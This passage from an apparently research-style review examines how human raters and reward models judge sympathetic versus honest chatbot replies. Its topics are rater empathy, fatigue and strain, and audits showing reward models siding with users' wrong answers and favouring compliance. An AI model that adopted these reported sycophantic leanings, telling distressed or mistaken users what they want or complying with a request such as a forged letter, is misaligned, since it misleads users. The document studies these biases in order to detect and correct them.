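The findings on empathy and gender can be reconciled, because a fairly strong effect of empathy could be almost invisible in a comparison by gender. In the study by Wang and colleagues, women's affective empathy was only 0.21 points higher than men's, so the two distributions overlapped heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of women and 42% of men would fall into the high-empathy half. Suppose high-empathy raters chose the comforting reply 30 percentage points more often, as in the invented example, and gender had no other effect. Women would then choose it only about 5 percentage points more often than men. Balancing a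 panel by gender would therefore do little to balance it by empathy.

People within a single group also disagree about how warm a chatbot should be. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and 23% asked for qualities such as kindness, friendliness or support. Among the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and the rest had mixed feelings. One participant wanted the model to "validate why I may feel certain ways". Another thought that even "a false compassion would go a long way". Others asked it to keep its distance or found a social AI creepy.

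The answers averaged only 40 words, so people who didn't mention warmth may still have liked it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked for demographic patterns, but only to suggest hypotheses for later work. PRISM could support a firmer test. It includes samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, which Kirk and colleagues matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

A rater's country is also a poor guide to their preferences. Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person picked one of four replies to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most of the replies were written to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, substantial numbers of people leaned each way. The survey dealt with values, not emotional tone, but the two can overlap, as in religious comfort.

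Raters' preference for replies that agree with the user also seems to differ little between countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when users made contested claims about morality or other people, Community Alignment's American raters favoured the more agreeable reply by 5.0 points, compared with 3.3 for all five countries together. The American result comes from 342 comparisons, about half of them ties, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

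### Experts and lay raters

Clinical training might matter more than a rater's age or gender, because clinicians learn to comfort people without endorsing everything they say. Researchers have found clearer differences between experts and lay raters in what they notice in a reply than in which replies they like.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) compared how three communication experts, a pool of crowdworkers and three language models judged 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. All of them answered the same 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated or dismissed the other person's emotions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, typical agreement was 0.58 among the experts but only 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. The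 language models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the replies that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. In one conversation, for example, the supporter remarked that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as nothing special. Four crowdworkers interpreted the remark in four different ways, and one thought it validated the person's emotions. On one of the datasets, crowdworkers had an hour of training but still did not reach the experts' level.

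This generosity distorts a reward model only if it benefits some replies more than others, because an extra point for every reply cancels out when a worker compares two of them. It might favor clumsy but well-meant replies, since Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for good intentions.

Lay raters seem to be more reliable when they compare conversations directly. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people chose between pairs of supportive conversations. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these choices into a ranking, which had a correlation of 0.85 with a language model's ranking of the same 150 conversations. People agreed with the model 65% of the time when its scores differed by 5 points, and 79% when they differed by 10. Lay raters can therefore recognise large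 differences in empathic skill, though their individual choices are noisier when the conversations are similar in quality.

For nine of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of them, the crowdworkers came closer than the experts to how supported those people said they felt, so the experts' answers are not necessarily the right ones. Kumar and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers and the people who asked for support may both have been polite. Still, if developers want replies that make people feel understood, a crowd may be a better guide than specialists. To avoid replies that encourage a mistaken view of events, developers need raters who can recognize them.

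In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. They distinguished comfort (close to acknowledgement) from endorsement (close to validation), which mostly means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. The friend and therapist replies were both more comforting than the default replies. The friend replies also endorsed more, while the therapist replies endorsed less and more often offered another way to see the situation.

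Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults looked for these behaviours in the same replies. The two experts agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, and a majority of lay raters detected 18 of them, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters were much better at spotting comfort, catching 86% of instances. They often missed endorsement even though the researchers had asked them to look for it, and ordinary raters may not be told to do this.

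The lay raters considered the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They showed no clear preference for replies that took the user's side, but they didn't mark them down either. This fits what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, where raters failed to penalise inappropriate agreement. It suggests that some of the problem is inattention rather than sympathy. The test wasn't very sensitive, though, because the friend's and the therapist's replies differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

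Chi and colleagues did not ask the experts which reply they preferred, so noticing endorsement might not have affected their preference. Endorsement was also the hardest behaviour for the experts to judge, with agreement of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort.

In one study, therapists' preferences resembled the public's. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, showed 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists pairs of answers to real mental-health questions, one by a therapist and one by a language model. They did not say that any answers might come from AI. Both groups generally rated the models' answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, and the therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable. The models' answers were longer and somewhat more positive in tone. Among the public, age, gender and education did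 not significantly predict the ratings, but people who had been in therapy for less than a year were less impressed by the models' answers than people who had never been in therapy.

The researchers had made sure that none of the replies was harmful, so the therapists had no chance to reject one that was soothing but dangerous. A good rating also seems not to have meant a recommendation, since 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn that they liked the replies, but not that they had this reservation.

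Clinicians also differ on the cases where their judgement would be most useful. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots, 15 licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations. They gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. Their ratings matched most often, 48% of the time, on whether the chatbot had detected a risk to the user, and 36% of the time on whether it had then done the right thing. Replacing crowdworkers with clinicians would change the mix of opinions, but the label on a difficult reply would still depend on which clinician rated it.

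## Do tired or distressed raters judge differently?

Raters seem to become less consistent over long projects, and they often answer differently when they see the same replies again. But nobody appears to have measured whether tiredness or distress makes them prefer more sympathetic replies.

If strain only made raters less consistent, it would weaken a lean towards sympathy. Suppose 60% of rested raters choose the reply that gives the grieving student her forged letter. If exhausted raters produce a fifth of the labels and choose at random, the overall figure drops to 58% and the reward gap between the two replies shrinks from 0.41 to 0.32. Strain would strengthen the lean only if it made raters more likely to choose the reply that provides the letter.

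### Fatigue over a long project

The most detailed measurements come from a different kind of task, sentiment labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a training round, they worked through seven batches, and the software recorded the time of every label. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

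The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, although the trend was clear for only two of the three. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as the students paying less attention. They may be right, but randomly ordered labels in the project's overall proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6. If the later batches contained fewer positive tweets, the runs would have lengthened without any loss of attention.

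Speed was a poor guide to quality. The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but they worked equally fast on tweets they agreed and disagreed about. The time between the students' labels predicted agreement much better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart.

The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students may have fitted the work in around their studies. The gaps between labels were short in the early batches and long in the late ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of the gaps from anything else that changed during the project. Students working at the same time may also have talked to each other, although they couldn't see one another's labels. Falling agreement also doesn't show whether the labels moved in a consistent direction,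 or which direction that was.

### Judging the same replies twice

Few studies have looked for fatigue in preference labelling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compares three ways of recording side-by-side judgements and reports that quality declined less over long sessions with its own method. But only five people used each method, so differences between the people could explain the result, and a decline in quality does not show a change in what raters prefer. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but its experiments used simulated annotators.

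There is better evidence that people change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers, and they preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one reply "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons that difference could be chance.

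Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% if people picked their favourite reply 80% of the time on each occasion (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). So the same person often judges the same pair differently on different days. However, the researchers didn't track participants' moods, so we don't know whether bad days favoured comforting replies.

The order of the two replies seems to matter less. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, repeated 10% of comparisons with the replies swapped, and human raters were more than 90% consistent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second reply by 5.1 percentage points. The later reply may have made a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second replies.

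Earlier items can influence a judgement too. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found that labels in three datasets depended partly on the preceding item, which could push the next label in either direction. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* also reports that people's judgements changed with the order of the items. These were not preference tasks, but a rater who has just read several harrowing conversations might judge the student's case differently from one who has been reading about tax forms.

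Developers can't easily identify tired raters by how fast they click. *ResponseRank* (2025) analysed preference data in which response time and agreement among raters had a correlation of only −0.08, even when each rater's times were compared with their own. Reply length accounted for much of that weak correlation.

### Did the rater have a preference at all?

A rater who gives two different answers to the same question may have had no settled opinion to record. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response and propose ways to detect them. Their examples come from their analysis of PRISM, where some people unknowingly scored the same reply more than once.

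| Kind of response | What happened | Example of one person's scores | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" | Repeat the identical item later |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever seemed important | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
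| Measurement artefact | The rater misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Swap the order of the options, and look for scores that make no sense |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Look for stable answers across these checks and consistent answers to related items |

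Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a rater gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these contradictions as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. This breakdown covers only the contradictions, not all ratings. The classification depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reasonable preference about the content, which helps explain why every contradiction about a greeting counted as a non-attitude. Contradictory ratings of replies to the grieving student would probably be classified as constructed preferences, since a rater could reasonably judge those replies by how comforting or how honest they are.

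The researchers tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Less consistent raters also tended to judge prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. In simulated panels of five, removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

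The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but that figure is the difference between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing one would move the average by only about 6.6 points. Removing either half, not only the less consistent one, also changed some verdicts. In an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

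The consistency measure also has a weakness, because a rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 100 looks more consistent than one who distinguishes mild prompts from serious ones. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the raters' inconsistency, because the contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks and depended on the content and wording. Age, gender, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so choosing a different panel probably wouldn't remove it. Temporary states such as tiredness could still contribute, but the study didn't track them.

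### The strain hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained psychological strain not only makes raters erratic but also leads them to prefer replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate the user unconditionally, mirror the user's emotions and delay practical advice. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data on preference raters.

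Strain could affect raters' labels in two ways. A worker who spent the morning labelling violent material for a safety project might still be upset when comparing chatbot replies in the afternoon. Or the comparisons themselves might be distressing, because users write about abuse, suicide and grief.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give two psychological reasons to expect tired or distressed raters to shift towards favouring validation. People often use their current feelings as evidence when judging how good something is. And according to attachment theory, an account of how people seek closeness and safety, distress makes people want comfort. A strained rater might therefore favour the kind of reply they would like to receive.

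That is plausible, but a rater is judging a reply to someone else. Long exposure to suffering might instead make people numb or impatient, so an exhausted rater might prefer the reply with one line of condolence and a draft email. The hypothesis holds only if strain pushes most raters the same way, and neither theory implies that it does.

### What is known about raters' working conditions

Most of the evidence that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on comes from content moderation and safety labelling. For example, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on outsourced workers who labelled toxic text to make ChatGPT safer. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a small group that could not keep up with the disturbing conversations it had to review. People in these jobs read upsetting material,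 but their main task is not choosing between replies.

Other reports cover data work more broadly. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes the labour behind chatbots and self-driving cars. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers American data workers' low wages, time pressure and lack of mental health protections. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some people do this work after a full day at another job. These workers may be tired before they start.

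*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article from 凤凰网, describes work closer to preference labelling. It follows Katya, who found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data. Her first project stopped two days after she began, and a supervisor later said it was cancelled. When Mercor offered her another, she joined an introductory call on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Her task was to assess chatbots' conversations with real users, including whether the tone was appropriate. She was probably tired and worried about money at the time, but nobody compared her judgements with ones she made when rested.

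Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that public sources rarely reveal how many people do both safety labelling and preference ranking, or what they read beforehand. The share of preference labels that strained raters produce is therefore unknown.

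### Why more labels would not remove a shared shift

The size of the problem would depend on how many labels raters make under strain and how far strain moves their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk combine the two in a simple formula:

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Here p₀ is the probability that an unstrained rater chooses a particular reply, f is the fraction of labels made under strain, and δ is the change in probability that strain causes. The reward model learns from the average, p̄. In the illustration, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so the average moves by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or 3 points.

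If unstrained raters are evenly split on the student's case, then in a set of 100 labels, the 80 unstrained ones include 40 votes for the yielding reply. Strain raises the probability of that vote from 50% to 65%, so the 20 strained labels include 13. The total is 53 votes instead of 50, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12.

Collecting more labels would reduce random error but not this shift. With 100 independent labels, chance could easily move the result by 10 points either way, and with 10,000 labels by only about 1 point. The larger sample would give a more precise estimate of 53%, but unstrained raters' answer is 50%. To get closer to 50%, developers would have to reduce the share of strained labels or the effect of strain.

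Raters at the same company may also have similar schedules and read similar material, so they may be tired or distressed at the same times. This correlation doesn't change the average shift in the formula, but it reduces the effective sample size, which is the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise estimate. If raters fall into groups of n, each rater gives one label, and labels from the same group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of raters divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

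Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply this to 1,000 raters in groups of 200. The last column below adds the approximate 95% margin of error for an evenly split choice:

| Correlation within groups | Effective sample size | Average shift | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 points | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 48 | 3 points | ±14 points |
| 0.2 | 25 | 3 points | ±20 points |

Even a modest correlation would make a 3-point shift very hard to detect. It could also tilt a particular dataset even when strain has no consistent direction overall. If one group has a bad month and starts favouring comfort, only four other groups can balance it. But nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, and the values of f and δ are also illustrative.

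Ordinary quality checks might miss a bias that tired or distressed raters share. If most raters share it, a check that looks for outliers could flag the rested minority instead. Developers also test reward models on comparisons they held back from training. If tired or distressed raters labelled those too, a model that had learned their bias would score well.

### How to test the hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

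1. The longer raters' total exposure to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Affected models validate users most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models offer much more validation than practical help or coping strategies.
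5. On borderline prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters' choices, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about finished models, where many things besides raters' strain could produce the same pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list deliberate design, features such as voice, users who read feelings into a model's replies, and system prompts or later training.

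The second prediction is especially weak evidence for strain, because well-rested raters would presumably also want more comfort for a bereaved student than for someone asking about tax. The researchers contrast this prediction with a model that is equally warm about everything, and they accept that a positive result could not show that strain was the cause.

Their proposed pilot has the same limit. It would compare Tulu 3, an openly available model, at three stages of training, using 200 prompts and five replies to each. But an AI judge, GPT-4o, rated the newly generated comparisons used in Tulu 3's preference training. The pilot could therefore test whether their measures of validation work, but not whether tired people changed the labels.

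Records of the labels would be more informative. If the hypothesis is right, raters should favour validation more as a session goes on or after a series of distressing prompts, and raters who share conditions should shift at about the same time. Researchers would need to compare similar prompts, since a batch of prompts from bereaved users may call for more comfort. Stable choices, after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the instructions, would count against the hypothesis.

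Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments that compare people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, with ethical review because of the risk of retraumatising participants. If strain moved choices from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 independent choices in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. If strain moved choices only to 53%, the same chance would require more than 4,000 in each condition.

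## Do reward models favour sympathetic replies?

Reward models often favour agreement even when the user is wrong, and those trained on PRISM favour replies that do what the user asks. There is much less evidence about comforting language. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a user's distress makes a reward model give higher scores to replies that give in.

### How an audit works

A reward model may learn a cruder rule than the one its raters followed. To check for this, researchers audit the trained model by changing one feature of a reply, keeping the rest as similar as they can, and seeing which version scores higher. They also ask people to choose between the two versions. For the grieving student, one version of the honest reply could include condolences and the other could leave them out.

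Changing only one feature of a reply is difficult, because a language model that makes it warmer may also make it longer or smoother. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each reply twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both had been rewritten by GPT-4o.

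This precaution matters because reward models also respond to writing style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely replies resembled the typical output of each of ten language models. The correlation between this resemblance and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Comparing a human-written reply with a machine's warmer version of it could therefore measure a preference for the machine's style rather than for warmth.

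Bharadwaj and colleagues report two rates for each feature. The skew rate is how often a reward model gives the exaggerated version the higher score. The miscalibration rate is how often its choice differs from the majority choice of three people. Both are necessary because a reward model and a panel could each pick the warmer reply in 50 of 100 pairs, and so have the same skew rate, but pick it in completely different pairs.

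### Agreement with the user

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. The researchers exaggerated five features of replies: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. On average, the models scored the exaggerated version higher more than 60% of the time, and their preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

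In this test, reward models favoured long and jargon-filled replies more than people did, but not sycophantic ones. The models chose longer replies 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and replies full of jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose structured replies 89.5% of the time, and people liked those about as much. People chose the more agreeable reply about half the time, and the models did so slightly less often.

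The models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, but the people agreed with one another only about as often as if they had flipped coins. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, and the sycophancy pairs averaged 74.1%. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, for an average of 75%. Either most people had no real preference or their preferences cancelled out. In both cases, the majority's choice was close to random, and no reward model could have predicted it well.

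The test was also mild. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language, but not to be "over the top". The 100 prompts expressed opinions on questions with no correct answer, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and there is no sign that the users were upset. Three AI judges in the same study chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, much more often than the reward models did.

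Fein and colleagues tested agreement with users on questions that have correct answers, covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. For each of five reward models, they kept only the questions on which the model scored the right answer above the wrong ones. They then added a right or wrong answer to the user's message and checked whether the model preferred that answer. A model that scored answers only on accuracy would prefer the user's answer 0% of the time when it was wrong and 100% of the time when it was right.

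| Reward model | Sided with the user's wrong answer | Sided with the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers probably rewarded some misconceptions because they couldn't tell which reply was true. That explanation doesn't apply here, because each reward model had already ranked the right answer first.

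AllenAI-Llama-8B shows the clearest bias towards the user's answer. It almost always kept the right answer when the user suggested it, so the extra text in the prompt was not what caused its errors, but it switched to the user's wrong answer more than half the time. The result for Skywork-Llama-8B is harder to interpret because it rejected the right answer about 11% of the time even when the user had suggested it. Some of its other errors may therefore also come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured the user's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong.

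The three Skywork models were trained the same way but started from different language models, and the rate at which they favoured agreement with a wrong answer ranged from 23.7% to 43.1%. So the preference labels can't be the only influence on how strongly a reward model favours agreement.

### Attempts to remove the preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, leaving the chosen one unchanged. In the student's case, the rejected reply would gain a line telling her how right she is about the professor, while the honest reply would stay the same. Because only the rejected replies in these new pairs contain the feature, further training on them should teach the reward model to stop rewarding it. *RewardExplainer* (2026)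 describes a later method that first identifies which features a reward model seems to favour, then uses the same kind of pair.

Across the five features, the repair reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and the average difference between the models' and people's skew rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement was on the jargon and vagueness features. Performance on a general test of reward models barely fell.

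Training on 500 such pairs did not help with sycophancy. The models chose the agreeable version 7.9 percentage points less often afterwards, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues call the rise an overcorrection, since the models had already chosen agreeable replies less often than people did. That may be right, but when people's majority choice is close to random, agreement with it can't show whether the training made the models better or worse.

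The method also has a more basic problem with agreement. An extra line of jargon rarely improves a reply, so a reward model can safely learn to penalise it, but agreeing with the user is often right. If agreeable language always lost in the training pairs, the model would learn to penalise justified agreement too, unless developers used only cases in which the user was wrong.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference from inside the reward model, without retraining it. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over examples with a feature, such as long answers, and subtracted the average over examples without it. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly represents the feature. They then removed that direction from every new example:

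$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product p · h measures how much of the feature an example contains. Removing that amount leaves a new list, h′, with none of the feature along the direction p. The reward model then calculates its score from h′ as usual.

This worked fairly well for simple features. In DeBERTa, the correlation between a reply's length and its score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the length direction lowered the five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The technique also reduced an unwarranted preference for confident answers over hedged ones.

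Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction associated with agreement, but they could not make the models agree less often with users who were wrong without also making them agree less often with users who were right, or causing other problems. If the direction had represented only agreement, removing it should have returned the models to how they behaved before the user made a suggestion, when they ranked all of these answers correctly. The loss of helpful agreement suggests that the direction also carried information the models used to identify good answers. This doesn't rule out a more sophisticated repair, but it suggests that agreement is not a separate behaviour that developers can simply remove.

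### Tone, comfort and compliance

Agreement is only one part of emotional accommodation. A reward model might also like cheerful language, comforting language or compliance.

The broadest test of positive language used replies of a single token, the word or fragment of text that a language model processes as one unit. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, which held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring tokens included "love", "wonder" and "hope", while another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

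Christian and colleagues compared these scores with two lists of words that psychologists use to measure sentiment. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as expected for a question about the greatest thing ever. In eight of the ten models, the difference in score between a mildly and a very positive word was larger than the difference between a mildly and a very negative one.

This could matter in training, because the policy would get a clearer signal for becoming more positive than for becoming less negative. Christian and colleagues suggest that the imbalance may arise partly because raters are usually asked which reply is better, rather than which is worse.

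But when the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the ten models also distinguished more finely among negative words, though only five did so individually. So these models reward words that suit the question, not simply positive ones. A cheerful reply to the student would be positive but inappropriate, and a good reward model might well score it low.

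Some preferences may be even more superficial. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that reward models can favour. Christian and colleagues found that many of their models gave common words higher scores, even after allowing for sentiment. If that holds for whole phrases, familiar condolences could score slightly higher for being familiar, as well as for being kind.

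Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) come closest to a direct audit of empathy in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained 25 small reward models on each of two datasets, PRISM and the English conversations from Community Alignment. Each model was trained on a different part of the data, so that every pair of replies was in the training data for 20 models and new to the other five. Automatic classifiers then labelled the replies for 84 features, including whether a reply acknowledged the user's emotional state, validated the user or complied with the request.

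Verhoeven and colleagues estimated how each feature affected the models' chance of picking the reply the person chose. The models favour a feature if they match the person's choice more often when the chosen reply has it and less often when only the rejected reply has it. The table shows some of these estimates for pairs the models had not trained on. A positive number means the models favoured the feature, and only the relative sizes within a dataset are meaningful.

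| Feature | PRISM: pairs that differed | PRISM: lean | Community Alignment: pairs that differed | Community Alignment: lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35.2% | +0.30 | 11.9% | +0.09 |
| Partial compliance | 23.2% | +0.39 | 11.7% | +0.08 |
| Validation | 8.1% | +0.09 | 9.4% | 0.00 |
| Acknowledging the user's emotional state | 0.9% | +0.02 | 0.2% | +0.21 |
| Accepting the user's framing without question | 14.5% | −0.18 | 3.2% | −0.07 |

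In PRISM, compliance affected the reward models' scores far more than validation or acknowledgement did. The models also tended to give lower scores to replies that accepted the user's framing without question, whereas a generally sycophantic reward model would score such replies higher. A caring tone, as measured by a separate classifier, had little effect in either dataset.

Acknowledgement had the largest estimate of the five in Community Alignment and the smallest in PRISM. Neither estimate is reliable, because the replies differed in acknowledgement in only about 540 of PRISM's 57,900 pairs and about 290 of Community Alignment's 137,000. People seem to have rarely brought up feelings that a reply could either acknowledge or ignore.

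The result for refusals is the most relevant to the forged letter. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models readily extend a preference for compliance to new prompts, but have to memorise cases where someone preferred a refusal. Even if raters sensibly chose the honest reply to the student, a reward model might learn to score that reply highly for her and still favour compliance when a different user asks for a forged reference.

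These are associations, so features that often accompany compliance may explain part of its apparent effect. The reward models were also small and matched people's choice of reply only 63% of the time in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment.

Still, the estimates show why agreement, positive tone and sympathy are poor substitutes for one another. The same PRISM models strongly rewarded compliance, barely rewarded acknowledgement, and penalised accepting the user's framing. A single sycophancy score would have hidden these differences. Positive tone is probably the worst substitute for sympathy, since comforting a bereaved person often means using sad words. Agreement is more useful, because telling the student that her professor is cruel is a form of agreement. But in Fein and colleagues' tests, the users whose views the reward models favoured had only suggested an answer and were not suffering.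 It is reasonable to expect a model that favours agreeing with a mistaken user to favour agreeing with a distressed one too, but the tests don't show that distress strengthens that preference.

### A direct test for sympathy

A direct audit would vary the user's distress as well as the reply. The pleading prompt could be the grieving student's request for the forged letter, and the neutral prompt could be the same request with no mention of her father's death or her crying. Her grief might justify an extension, but it doesn't make the letter true, so the right answer is the same for both prompts.

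The researchers would then write four replies. Two would provide the letter, and two would decline and draft an honest request for more time. One reply of each kind would be warm and the other plain. The warm wording has to suit both prompts, so "I'm sorry you're going through this" would work better than a mention of her father. Suppose a reward model gave the replies these invented scores:

| Reply | Neutral prompt | Pleading prompt |
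|---|---|---|
| Honest, plain | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Honest, warm | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Forged letter, plain | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Forged letter, warm | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Only the reward gaps between replies to the same prompt matter, so the plain letter's rise from 1.0 to 1.4 between the two prompts means nothing by itself.

The gaps are comparable. Under the neutral prompt, the letter scores 1.0 below the honest reply, whether both are plain or both are warm. Under the pleading prompt, it scores only 0.4 below. The change in the gap is the difference of differences that would reveal sympathy:

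$$\big[r(\text{pleading}, \text{letter}) - r(\text{pleading}, \text{honest})\big] - \big[r(\text{neutral}, \text{letter}) - r(\text{neutral}, \text{honest})\big] = -0.4 - (-1.0) = +0.6$$

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance of choosing the letter rises from 27% to 40%. The letter is unchanged, so the increase comes from what the student said about her situation.

Warm wording adds 0.3 under the neutral prompt and 0.8 under the pleading one, so the same calculation for warmth gives +0.5. This result has a different meaning, because the reward model gives kindness a larger bonus when the user is upset, and the increase is the same for honest replies and forged letters. That is a desirable response to the user's distress, which developers would want to keep.

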